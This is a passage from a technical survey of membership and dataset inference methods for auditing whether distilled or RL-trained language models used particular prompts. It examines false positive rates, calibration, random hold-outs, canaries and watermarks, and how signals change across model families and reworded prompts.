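The same attacks may still work on distilled students despite these poor results, because distillation often repeats a small set of prompts many times, whereas Pythia had been trained on each text once among a vast number of others. The design does carry over. A provider that logs the order of its prompts could audit a checkpoint saved partway through the first pass, using prompts scheduled for later in that pass as non-members. This works only during the first pass, because afterwards every prompt is a member. An outsider can't use the method without the training data and its order.

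### One threshold or one per topic

The OLMo 2 study deals with the matching problem by using coin flips to assign documents at random. To form the pairs, Banaei and colleagues sorted documents by source and length and matched neighbours with similar difficulty under the starting checkpoint. Before training, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates. Their main analysis uses the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once in training.

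Because each non-member has a matched partner, it was possible to measure how much a badly chosen threshold weakens the test. With the ideal comparison model and a single threshold for all documents, the test identified 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. The highest-scoring non-members were arXiv papers, and they raised the threshold to a level that documents from other sources rarely reached. With a separate threshold for each group of documents, the test identified 16.5% of members. The standardised score identified 8.8% with one threshold and 31.4% with separate ones.

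Most of the improvement came from short, formulaic texts. With separate thresholds, the plain score identified 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. An auditor with a mixed set of prompts should therefore set thresholds by type, if each type has enough non-members.

A threshold also applies to only one version of a model. After Banaei and colleagues applied the official post-training to both models, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The effect size in a given pair correlated at only 0.32 with its size before post-training. An auditor testing a later release would need to recalibrate, and would probably flag many documents that were not flagged before.

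### How precise is a low false positive rate?

Yang and colleagues report that PAMA has a TPR of 24.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, which allows one false positive among 1,000 non-members. An exact 95% interval for one in 1,000 runs from 0.003% to 0.56%, so the result is compatible with an actual FPR more than five times the reported one.

The same calculation for other results gives:

| Result | Non-members | Reported FPR | False positives allowed | Exact 95% interval |
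| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPD on S1 | 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Leaky | 512 | 1% | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| PAMA on MATH | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| DIBA on MATH | about 254, if half the 508 prompts | 0.1% | 0 | 0% to 1.4% |
| OLMo 2, documents seen once | 4,832 | 1% | 48 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| OLMo 2, papers seen eight times | about 100 | 1% | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

DIBA's evaluation can't distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from one of 1%. Liu and colleagues also report TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% for groups of as few as 47 prompts, where the 0.1% label is even less meaningful. Leaky's figures at 1% are more reliable, though the actual FPR could still be about twice as high.

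Another problem with PAMA's figure is that its threshold was set on the same non-members used to evaluate it. Yang and colleagues report the highest TPR at which no more than 0.1% of the 1,000 non-members are false positives, which puts the threshold just above the second-highest non-member score. A new non-member's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps around the existing scores, and two of these are above the threshold. The expected FPR on new prompts is therefore about 0.2%, twice the reported value. Repeating the cross-validation five times didn't fix this because it added no new non-members.

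The pool may also have been smaller than 1,000. All 36 TPRs in their MATH ablation are multiples of 0.002. A pool of 500 members would produce this pattern, but a pool of 1,000 would be very unlikely to. If there were also only 500 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% would allow no false positives, and the confidence interval for the true FPR would extend up to 0.74%.

With thousands of non-members, the choice of threshold matters much less. When Banaei and colleagues set the threshold on some pairs and tested it on others, they still identified 3.8% of members, and the false positive rate on the test pairs was 1.01%.

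### From a false positive rate to the share of correct flags

Suppose a company tests 100,000 prompts from its logs, and a competitor used 1% of them to train a student. There are 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members. With PAMA's reported TPR, the test flags 244 members. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of members among the tested prompts. The result depends heavily on the actual FPR:

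| Actual FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 244 | 99 | 71% |
| 0.2% | 244 | 198 | 55% |
| 0.56% | 244 | 554 | 31% |

The company wouldn't know which row applied, and it couldn't tell from the number of flags. The first row has 343 flags, but 100,000 prompts with no members would produce the same number if the actual FPR were 0.34%, which is well within PAMA's interval.

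The share of tested records that are members matters just as much. For Leaky, the mean TPR of 46.5% at an FPR of 1% means that 32% of flags are correct if 1% of the tested records are members, and 98% if half are. For OLMo 2 documents seen once, Banaei and colleagues calculated that 79% of flags would be correct if half the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. A positive result is therefore much more convincing when it comes from a short list of prompts already suspected on other evidence than from a search through a large log.

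An auditor can also control the expected share of false flags directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $m$ candidates, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th lowest is at most $qi/m$, and flags the $i$ candidates with the lowest p-values. Here $q$ is the highest expected share of false flags the auditor will accept. Flagging 300 of 100,000 prompts with $q$ at 5% requires the 300th-lowest p-value to be at most 0.00015, and a p-value that low takes at least 6,666 non-members.

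Banaei and colleagues applied this procedure with $q$ at 5%. The plain score flagged no members, even when half the candidates were members. At that proportion, the standardised score correctly flagged an average of 54 of the 4,832 members and wrongly flagged 3 non-members. When 5% or fewer of the candidates were members, it flagged almost none. Screening each group of documents separately worked better. The plain score then correctly flagged 617 members and wrongly flagged 17 non-members, again with half the candidates being members. All but 24 of those 617 were StackExchange posts.

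### The case against membership inference as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a more basic objection. They are a different group from the developers of TPD, and their targets are large commercial models whose training data is secret. In their view, the FPR that matters for an accusation is the chance that the test would flag this particular text if the developer had left it out and trained the model anyway:

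$$\mathrm{FPR}(x) = \Pr_{f \,\sim\, \text{training without } x}\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ on model } f\big]$$

Estimating this would require training many models on the developer's data with the text removed. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and even the developer could rarely afford to retrain a large model.

Calibration keeps the model fixed and varies the text, so it measures a different probability from the chance that the test wrongly flags a particular text across models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half of all models trained without a certain text give it a loss of 0, and the other half give it a loss of 1. Every other unused text has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 makes no errors on the other texts, so its calibrated FPR is zero, but it wrongly flags the first text for half of the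 models trained without it.

They also reject two popular ways of finding better non-members. The first compares texts from just before a model's training cutoff with texts from just after it. This reduces the difference in dates, but the developer may have collected a given source much earlier, in which case neither group contains members. The stated cutoff may also be wrong.

The second compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. A final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publication can influence other texts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign the real name a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, news and encyclopedia articles about them.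 A well-known puzzle could mislead a prompt audit in the same way if the student had been trained on discussions of it.

The argument is less decisive for distilled students, which can be small enough to retrain. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in research settings where experimenters control the data and can train models without the candidate. But estimating the FPR precisely for one prompt takes many such models. If a test flagged a prompt on none of eight models trained without it, its FPR on that prompt could still be as high as 37%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 370 models, again with no flags.

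A calibrated FPR is still useful because it measures how often the test wrongly flags non-members similar to the candidate, but it can't rule out that the candidate is an exception. Choosing the prompt at random before training can solve this problem, because the calculation then accounts for the chance of picking an exceptional prompt.

### Random choices made before training

Suppose an owner creates a set $\mathcal{X}$ of alternative versions of a text, releases one at random and keeps the rest secret. After training, the owner scores every version and claims membership only if the released one ranks among the top $k$. Zhang and colleagues show that the FPR is then at most

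$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

This holds because at most $k$ versions can rank among any model's top $k$. If the model is independent of the owner's random choice, the chance that the owner released one of those versions is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 versions and the released one ranked first, this limit is 0.1%. Unlike PAMA's 0.1%, it isn't an estimate from a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using this test with canaries, random strings that an owner plants in a text, for example in the hidden code of a web page. A meaningless string is unlikely to influence anything else in the training data, so the test avoids the Harry Potter problem.

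The test needs to be modified for distillation prompts. The student doesn't train to predict the prompt, so training may hardly change the likelihood of a random string inside it. The owner could instead write 100 versions of a mathematics problem with different numbers, release one at random and rank all 100 by a score such as TPD or teacher alignment gain. The bound holds for any score. But training on one version would probably also improve the student on the others, so the test could miss many members. A developer might also filter out a prompt that looked odd.

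Randomly holding out prompts is a simpler option. The owner pairs similar prompts and flips a coin to decide which prompt in each pair to release and which to keep secret. The secret prompts are then properly matched non-members for calibration. A single pair proves little, because the released prompt would score higher half the time by chance.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the system generating the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A teacher's owner could watermark the teacher's responses. A positive result would then show that the student had learned from watermarked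 text, but it would not identify the prompts.

The other is extraction, getting the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage. If there are $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts to try and $|\mathcal{U}|$ plausible, equally likely outputs, the chance of a false match is at most roughly $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, but there are enormously many for a passage of 50 unpredictable tokens.

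| Evidence | What the owner must do before training | What the owner does afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random hold-out | Release a random part of a set of similar prompts and keep the rest secret | Compare released and held-out prompts |
| Random canary | Release one of many versions at random | Rank the released version among the others |
| Watermark | Add the pattern to the text before releasing it | Test the student's output for the pattern |
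| Extraction | Nothing | Try to make the student reproduce the text |

An owner who did not prepare before training can therefore use only extraction, which is poorly suited to prompts because the student is never trained to generate them.

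## Failures on shared skills, mastered prompts and other model families

Calibration limits how often a test wrongly flags a prompt, but it can't strengthen a weak signal. Much of the weakness has identifiable causes. Training on other prompts may improve the student's performance on the candidate prompt almost as much as training on that prompt would, or the student may have mastered it before training began. Detectors also fail on models trained with a different recipe. Some methods do worse on particular model families too, but there is much weaker evidence that the family itself is the cause.

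### When all the prompts train one skill

The gradient argument that Yang and colleagues give for PAMA shows why shared skills are a problem. As before, suppose there are 1,000 training prompts and every gradient has length 1, but let the product of any two different gradients be $c$. A member then scores $1 + 999c$ and a non-member $1000c$, so the member's lead is

$$(1 + 999c) - 1000c = 1 - c$$

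A member's lead over a non-member shrinks as the prompts become more alike. If $c$ is 1, every prompt pushes the weights in the same direction, so a non-member gains as much from 1,000 other prompts as a member gains from itself and 999 others.

Scores also vary from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to membership. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the AUC falls quickly as $c$ rises:

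| Product of two gradients ($c$) | Member's lead | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Yang and colleagues ran PAMA on three tasks with different levels of cross-prompt generalisation: MATH, MBPP (short Python exercises) and a synthetic addition task. PAMA worked well where little of what was learned from one prompt carried over to others. At the middle level of generalisation, it identified fewer members at strict false positive rates, and at the highest level it performed close to chance.

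However, *Policy Alignment* is inconsistent about which task has high generalisation. Its text calls MATH the high-generalisation task and the additions the low one, which would mean that PAMA was close to guessing on MATH. But the paper also reports AUCs between 0.812 and 0.916 for PAMA on MATH with full teacher probabilities, so the text has probably swapped the two labels. Additions all use the same procedure, whereas competition problems need many different ones. The paper also introduces the additions as a "synthetic boundary dataset", which fits a task chosen to make the method fail. The finding that PAMA does little better than guessing on simple additions depends on the labels having been swapped.

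### How much do unused prompts improve?

Liu and colleagues, who developed DIBA, measured the effect more directly on models trained with RLVR. They built two sets of mathematics problems, each with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One set contained original problems from MATH's training split, and the other came from a synthetic version of MATH with more complicated wording in the problems and solutions. DIBA separated members from non-members almost perfectly on the original problems and did much worse on the reworded ones.

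Liu and colleagues' explanation is that training on the reworded problems carried over more to problems the model had not seen. Their success rates partly support this. The table gives the success rate on training prompts minus the rate on held-out prompts, in percentage points:

| Model and algorithm | Original, start | Original, end | Reworded, start | Reworded, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
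| 3B, GRPO | 11.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 | 10.6 |
| 3B, DAPO | 16.2 | 43.3 | 0.9 | 28.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 3.2 | 32.8 | −0.5 | 13.3 |
| 7B, DAPO | 9.7 | 37.5 | 1.4 | 23.6 |

After training, every model had a wider gap on the original problems than on the other set. With GRPO, the gap also grew about twice as much on the original problems, as the explanation predicts. With DAPO, the 3B model's gap grew by 27 points on both sets, so the entire difference between the sets existed before training.

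Unless Liu and colleagues measured the two success rates differently, the original members were easier than the original non-members before any training. DIBA uses the earlier success rate as a feature, so its classifier could exploit this difference in difficulty. The near-perfect result on the original problems therefore probably overstates how well DIBA works when generalisation is low.

Both sets come from MATH, and Liu and colleagues place the MATH problems from their main experiments between the two sets. An auditor therefore can't tell from the subject of the prompts alone how strong the signal will be.

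### Mastered prompts

RLVR hardly changes the model on a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. To see how this affects an audit, Liu and colleagues sorted their main MATH prompts into three groups and fitted a separate classifier for each. A mastered prompt is one that both checkpoints always solved, and a never-learned prompt is one that neither ever solved. The third group contains all the others, on which the model was mostly still learning. These are DIBA's AUCs, with the number of prompts in brackets:

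| Model and algorithm | Mastered | Never learned | Still learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.551 (119) | 0.687 (108) | 0.765 (281) |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.518 (118) | 0.559 (95) | 0.912 (294) |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.525 (191) | 0.661 (76) | 0.877 (240) |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.485 (189) | 0.528 (69) | 0.937 (250) |

DIBA did no better than guessing on mastered prompts. With groups this small, an AUC can vary by chance by about 0.05, so none of the four values in that column is clearly different from 0.5.

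Within the mastered group, both success rates are 100% for every prompt, so they can't help the classifier, which is left with only the three probability features. The failure of those features suggests that training on a mastered prompt didn't change the model's probabilities in a way they could detect. Responses to mastered prompts also changed less between the two checkpoints than responses to other prompts did.

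DIBA's results on the never-learned prompts are harder to explain. The success rates of these prompts are equally uninformative, but DIBA still had AUCs of 0.687 and 0.661 on them under GRPO, compared with 0.559 and 0.528 under DAPO. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues don't test, is that DAPO skips prompts whose responses are all wrong, whereas GRPO keeps them and still applies its penalty for moving away from the earlier checkpoint. That penalty could leave a small trace on members.

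The same pattern appeared in a model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. The AUC was 0.807 under GRPO and 0.771 under DAPO on prompts where the model was still learning. It ranged from 0.382 to 0.527 on the other two groups of prompts. The lowest AUC, 0.382, comes from only 47 mastered prompts.

The problem gets worse as models improve. The 3B model had mastered about 23% of the prompts, and the 7B model about 37%. A stronger model would probably have mastered more, and if an owner's prompts are fairly easy, DIBA might be able to test hardly any of them.

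How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If a model could already solve a benchmark question every time, training on that question did little to inflate its score, so it matters little if a contamination check misses it. A miss matters more to the owner of a licensed prompt collection, because the developer may have used the prompts without permission even if the model learned nothing from them. In either case, the auditor can run the candidates through the earlier checkpoint first and report those it always solves as untestable, instead of counting them as evidence that the developer didn't use them.

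In on-policy distillation, the nearest equivalent to a mastered prompt is one on which the student already matched the teacher, even if both were wrong. Training on such a prompt changes the student little. A similar lack of change may explain TPD's weak results on S1.1.

### False positives on easy prompts

Easy prompts also produce most of DIBA's false positives. Liu and colleagues found that the model's success rate on these falsely flagged prompts was fairly high at the earlier checkpoint and very high at the later one. The model had become more reliable on them through training on other problems.

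Suppose the earlier checkpoint solves a non-member problem in six of eight attempts and the later one solves it in all eight. A member could easily have the same record. The divergence and likelihood features of the false positives were usually much less extreme than their success rates. This difference should have counted against membership, but the classifier often gave the success rates more weight.

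Requiring a large change in probability as well as a high success rate might remove some of these errors, but it would also miss members on which the model's probabilities changed little. For one of the four models, it would exclude the members that DIBA identified most confidently.

### Detectors fitted on another recipe

That was the 3B model trained with DAPO, where those members had unusually low divergence instead of unusually high. A rule learned from one model can therefore give reversed predictions on another.

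When Liu and colleagues moved classifiers between the four models, performance fell relatively little if only the model size changed, but much more if the algorithm changed. Classifiers transferred between the two DAPO models even though the models' divergence features pointed in opposite directions, probably because the classifiers relied mainly on success rates. Success rates alone kept most of DIBA's TPR on the 3B DAPO model. There is no reason to expect the same stability when auditing distilled students with probabilities alone.

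Liu and colleagues' GRPO and DAPO runs differed in more than the algorithm, although they present the poor transfer as a difference between algorithms. For each batch of 512 prompts, GRPO updated the weights once and DAPO 16 times, at the same learning rate. DAPO also allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, four times GRPO's limit. An auditor who guesses the algorithm correctly but gets these settings wrong might still fit a poor classifier. Classifiers fitted on DAPO models often transferred better than those fitted on GRPO models, but two algorithms and two model sizes are too few to treat this as a rule.

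The training algorithm doesn't reliably predict the strength of the signal either. DIBA was more accurate under DAPO than under GRPO on text problems, but less accurate on geometry problems, where its AUC was 0.691 under DAPO and 0.728 under GRPO. Liu and colleagues report that the DAPO run converged poorly on the geometry problems, so the model had learned less that an audit could detect.

The number of passes over the data also does not reliably predict how well DIBA identifies members. Its main results come from models trained for 60 passes, but its AUCs of about 0.7 on constrained instructions and calls to software tools came from models trained for only two passes, in much smaller batches. On the tool calls, DIBA identified about 23% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, a higher share than on any of the four models in the main MATH experiments.

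### Why transfer works better in one direction

Liu and colleagues' classifiers also transferred better from hard-to-audit prompts (the reworded mathematics problems) to easier ones (the original problems) than in the reverse direction.

An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose the success rate on the original problems rises by 40 points for the average member and 10 for the average non-member, while on the reworded problems it rises by 25 and 15 points. A classifier fitted on the original problems might put its cutoff halfway between the two averages, at 25, and about half the reworded members would fall below it. A classifier fitted on the reworded problems would put its cutoff at 20, which is also well between the original problems' averages of 10 and 40.

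Another possible explanation is that the original members started with a higher success rate than the non-members. A classifier fitted on the original problems could learn to treat a high starting success rate as a sign of membership, which would not help on the reworded problems, where the two groups started with equal rates. The asymmetry may therefore be due more to one badly matched set of prompts than to a difference between strong and weak signals.

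Liu and colleagues call the test exploratory because the cost of RLVR limited them to one substitute model, apparently for each combination of size and algorithm. With more substitute models, an auditor could check whether a classifier's performance depends on the particular prompts used to fit it.

### Results by model family

Researchers have tried several membership tests on more than one family of models. The table gives the AUCs, with a range where a study tested several students, subjects or scores. "Older reference attacks" are LiRA, RMIA and InfoRMIA, which Lu and colleagues ran on the same students they attacked with Leaky.

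| Method and data | Qwen | Gemma | Other families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAMA, MATH, full teacher probabilities | 0.894 | 0.812 | InternLM 0.916 |
| Leaky, mathematics | 0.913 to 0.925 | 0.832 | – |
| Leaky, medical questions | 0.837 to 0.966 | 0.826 | – |
| Leaky, programming | 0.843 to 0.901 | 0.839 | – |
| Older reference attacks, reference answers | 0.496 to 0.740 | 0.478 to 0.527 | – |
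| Older reference attacks, student's trajectories | 0.705 to 0.949 | 0.711 to 0.784 | – |
| TPD, S1 | 0.855 to 0.918 | 0.943 | Llama 0.927, Mistral 0.953 |
| DIBA, models trained with RLVR on MATH | 0.713 to 0.835 | – | – |
| DIBA, distilled students | 0.484 to 0.623 | 0.472 to 0.565 | – |

PAMA and Leaky both had their lowest AUCs on Gemma. For PAMA, the difference was larger at a 1% FPR, where it identified 21.4% of members on Gemma, 43.8% on Qwen and 47.4% on InternLM. Adding teacher alignment gain to the other features raised the AUC by 0.061 on Gemma, 0.107 on Qwen and 0.102 on InternLM. When the teacher returned only its ten most probable tokens, PAMA's AUC on Gemma fell to 0.791.

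For Leaky, only the mathematics gap is large enough to be convincing as a difference in AUC. Gemma trailed the lowest Qwen student by 0.011 on medical questions and 0.004 on programming, which chance could easily produce with 512 members and 512 non-members. At a 1% FPR, the gap was clear in all three subjects:

| Subject | TPR on Gemma | Lowest TPR on a Qwen student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 20.7% | 41.8% |
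| Medical questions | 35.0% | 44.9% |
| Programming | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The older reference attacks were close to guessing on Gemma when applied to reference answers. When applied to the student's own trajectories with the same reference models, their AUCs rose to between 0.711 and 0.784. The Gemma student had therefore retained detectable information about its training records, but the attacks detected little of it from reference answers. The same attacks also did poorly on reference answers for the Qwen students on programming, where no AUC exceeded 0.583.

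Zhang and colleagues, who developed TPD, found the opposite ranking, with higher AUCs on Gemma, Llama and Mistral than on any Qwen student trained on the same data. Gemma therefore isn't inherently harder to audit, and no family did worst across all the methods.

### What else differs between the families

Each study used a different Gemma model. Yang and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, Lu and colleagues used Gemma-4-E2B, and Zhang and colleagues used the older Gemma-7B. These models differ in size and generation, so even a weakness found in all three would be hard to attribute to anything they share.

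Model size doesn't reliably explain the results. PAMA's AUC falls as the students get larger, from 0.916 for InternLM 1.8B to 0.812 for Gemma 4B. But each family has only one student, so size and family change together. TPD's AUC instead rises with size within Qwen on S1, from 0.855 at 7B to 0.918 at 32B.

Leaky's AUC on medical questions was much higher for Qwen3-1.7B than for Qwen3-4B (0.966 compared with 0.848). This difference may not be due to size, because Lu and colleagues also trained the smaller student at two and a half times the learning rate and with a smaller teacher. Between model families, they also varied the learning rate, the teacher and sometimes the form of the loss. Any of these could change how much the student retains about a record.

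The amount a student learned is a natural explanation, since more training usually strengthens the signal. Gains in accuracy don't support it here. In PAMA's experiments, Gemma improved the most on MATH and had the lowest AUC:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) | PAMA's AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 52.1% | 78.9% | 26.8 | 0.812 |
| InternLM | 43.2% | 67.7% | 24.5 | 0.916 |
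| Qwen | 65.3% | 84.3% | 19.0 | 0.894 |

In the mathematics experiments with Leaky, the Gemma student gained 3.1 percentage points on AIME 2024. Two Qwen students gained only 2.1 points, but Leaky had AUCs of 0.922 and 0.925 on them.

However, a student can become more accurate without memorising particular prompts. If it learns a general method, it will improve on the test and may show little difference between members and non-members. If Gemma generalised more from one prompt to another, it could have gained more accuracy and leaked less. This would fit Yang and colleagues' results, but they don't report how much each model family improved on non-members.

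TPD offers the cleanest comparison because its students trained on the same questions and Gemini responses, and four of them are similar in size. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.855, while the Llama, Gemma and Mistral students, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had AUCs of at least 0.927. Size and the teacher's text can't explain this difference.

Those three students may have memorised more under the same recipe. Min-K% on the questions alone had AUCs between 0.535 and 0.564 for them. For Qwen, it reached a similar AUC (0.572) only at ten times the usual learning rate, where TPD had an AUC of 0.956. Comparing students with a similar loss on the training responses would show whether the families still differ.

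### Fitting on one family and testing on another

A method that works on several families may still need refitting for each one. PAMA and DIBA used a separate classifier for each student. Leaky used new reference models, although Lu and colleagues kept its formula and slope. These results show that the methods can work on a new family when the auditor has suitable data from it.

An auditor without labelled members needs a detector fitted on one model family to work on another, which is harder to achieve. None of the studies in the table tests this. Liu and colleagues come closest by testing transfer between 3B and 7B models, but they use only the Qwen2.5 family and leave other architectures to future work.

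TPD has no weights to fit, and Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for every family. Its AUCs show that the same formula ranks members above non-members in several families, but they don't show that one threshold would work for all of them. If Mistral's next-token probabilities are generally more concentrated than Qwen's, a threshold set on Qwen could flag many Mistral non-members as members, even though TPD ranks prompts well within each family.

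Different tokenizers create a similar problem for any score averaged over tokens. Suppose one model encodes a three-digit number as a single token with a probability of 0.5, and another splits it into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1. The number is equally probable under both models, but the average log-probability per token is −0.69 for the first and −0.23 for the second. A classifier cutoff fitted to one model would therefore be wrong for the other.

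An auditor could reduce these differences by standardising each feature against known non-members scored with the new model. This would correct a shift in typical values, but it wouldn't help if members had high divergence in one family and low divergence in the other, as happened between two models in the same family under DIBA.

### Reworded questions

A developer can also rewrite each question before distillation so that it no longer matches the owner's copy. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini paraphrase the S1 questions, then ran TPD with the paraphrases on students that had apparently trained on the original wording.

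| Student | TPD, original wording | TPD, reworded | Best question-based score, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.870 | 0.692 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.918 | 0.691 | 0.574 |

TPD lost between half and just over two thirds of its advantage over guessing when the questions were reworded. This fits the explanation that TPD detects the memorised opening of a response. The student learned that opening after one particular question, and a reworded question gives it a different starting point. Some of the signal remains, so the student must connect some of what it memorised with the content of the problem as well as its exact wording.

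The remaining signal is too weak to support an accusation about a single question. With 200 questions on each side, even an AUC of 0.615 is clearly better than chance, but Zhang and colleagues report no TPR at a low FPR for the reworded questions. A developer trying to evade TPD could also hide much of the evidence cheaply and easily by rewriting the prompts with a language model.

Rewording also makes a positive result harder to interpret. An owner would want the test to flag a prompt that the developer had only rephrased. But a test that detects rephrased prompts may also flag an equivalent problem that someone else wrote independently, and the owner would have no claim over the developer's use of that problem.

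## From a single prompt to a whole set of prompts

The owner of a prompt collection often needs to know only whether a developer used the collection, not which prompts were used. Averaging a score over many prompts removes much of the noise, so a score that is nearly useless on one prompt can be enough to tell. Researchers call this dataset inference. It depends even more on well-chosen non-members than a test of one prompt does, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic difference between the collection and the non-members. Related tests pool evidence to find out whether a student learned from a particular teacher, which is easier to establish but provides little information about any one prompt.

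### How much pooling helps

Suppose the scores of members and non-members both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and members score higher by $d$ on average. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.18. On a single prompt this is almost worthless, since a threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch only 1.6% of members.

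The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for 500 prompts. If all 500 are members, their average should be about four standard errors above the non-member average. An average that high would occur by chance about four times in 100,000 if none were members.

The table shows how many members it takes to put the expected average three standard errors above the non-member average:

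| AUC on one prompt | Shift in standard deviations | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 1,789 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 285 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 71 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 17 |
| 0.875 | 1.63 | 4 |

These numbers apply if the developer used every prompt in the set. If it used only 30% of them, the average shift is 30% as large and the test needs about eleven times as many prompts.

Pooling scores across many prompts could make some of the weaker scores useful. TPD had an AUC of 0.615 on reworded questions, which corresponds to a shift of 0.41 standard deviations between members and non-members. Comparing 200 reworded members with 200 non-members would give a difference of about four standard errors, so the set may still be detectable even if rewording hides each prompt. Pooling can't help when a score doesn't separate members from non-members at all, as with DIBA on distilled mathematics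 students, where its mean AUC was 0.491.

### Two assumptions

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the non-member average and that the scores are independent.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the non-member average from unused prompts. With 500 of them, the expected lead falls from 4.0 to 2.8 standard errors because both averages are now uncertain. A poor match between the candidate and unused prompts is a more serious problem. If the unused prompts score 0.18 standard deviations lower only because they are harder, the test shows the same lead of 2.8 standard errors even when the developer used none of the candidates. With 5,000 prompts on each side, this false lead grows to 8.9 standard errors.

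Independence fails when something raises or lowers many scores together. Cross-prompt generalisation does this, and near-copies of one problem provide little more evidence than a single copy. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 500 prompts, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the lead from 4.0 to 1.6 standard errors, and no number of prompts could raise it above 1.8. When the auditor subtracts one average from the other, influences that affect candidates and non-members equally cancel, but influences specific to a topic remain if the candidates are mostly algebra and the non-members mostly geometry.

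A random hold-out deals with both problems. Suppose the owner released one prompt at random from each of 500 pairs. If the developer used none of the released prompts, each has an even chance of outscoring its partner, and the random choices keep the 500 comparisons independent even if the prompts are closely related. At an AUC of 0.55, the released prompt would outscore its partner in about 275 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many only 1.4% of the time.

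### Dataset inference on language models

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, brought the method to language models. Their example is an author who suspects that a model trained on a published book and who still has unpublished drafts. The test goes like this:

1. Divide the published passages and the unpublished ones into two parts each.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every passage, including versions of loss, Min-K% and the zlib ratio.
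3. On the first parts, fit a linear regression that learns which scores distinguish published from unpublished passages.
4. Apply the regression to the second parts and compare the two averages with a t-test.

The third step is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. Fitting the regression on some passages and testing it on others keeps the result from reflecting a difference that exists only in the passages used for fitting.

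Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on the 20 parts of the Pile, the dataset used to pretrain them. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts, the p-value for the 12B model was below 0.1 on every part, and often far lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough to get below 0.1. Comparing validation texts with other validation texts always gave p-values above 0.1, but these checks used only 500 texts on each side, so they were less likely to reveal a small bias.

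The positive results depended on training and validation texts that came from the same source. Few owners have both, and drafts can differ from the final version in quality. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), slight differences between the tested texts and the held-out texts caused dataset inference to wrongly flag five sets that the model had not trained on. The paper proposes generating the held-out texts with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested both approaches along with other contamination checks, and just over 60% of all outcomes were correct. The original method worked in a controlled setting but became unreliable on real benchmarks, whose splits may differ in difficulty. With synthetic held-out texts, the difference between real and generated writing outweighed any sign of memorisation.

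An owner with only a few prompts needs a different statistical test. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) pools paragraphs to test single documents as well as collections. For fewer than 30 scores, it replaces the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

### A provider's query log as the audit set

A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model already has a set to pool, the prompts in its API logs. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, tested this idea. They assume that the logged questions were in the student's training set, and ask whether the student learned from the teacher's reasoning or from another source. Their method adapts LiRA:

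1. Collect the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions.
2. Fine-tune 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, each on a random half of the questions.
3. Measure how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question.
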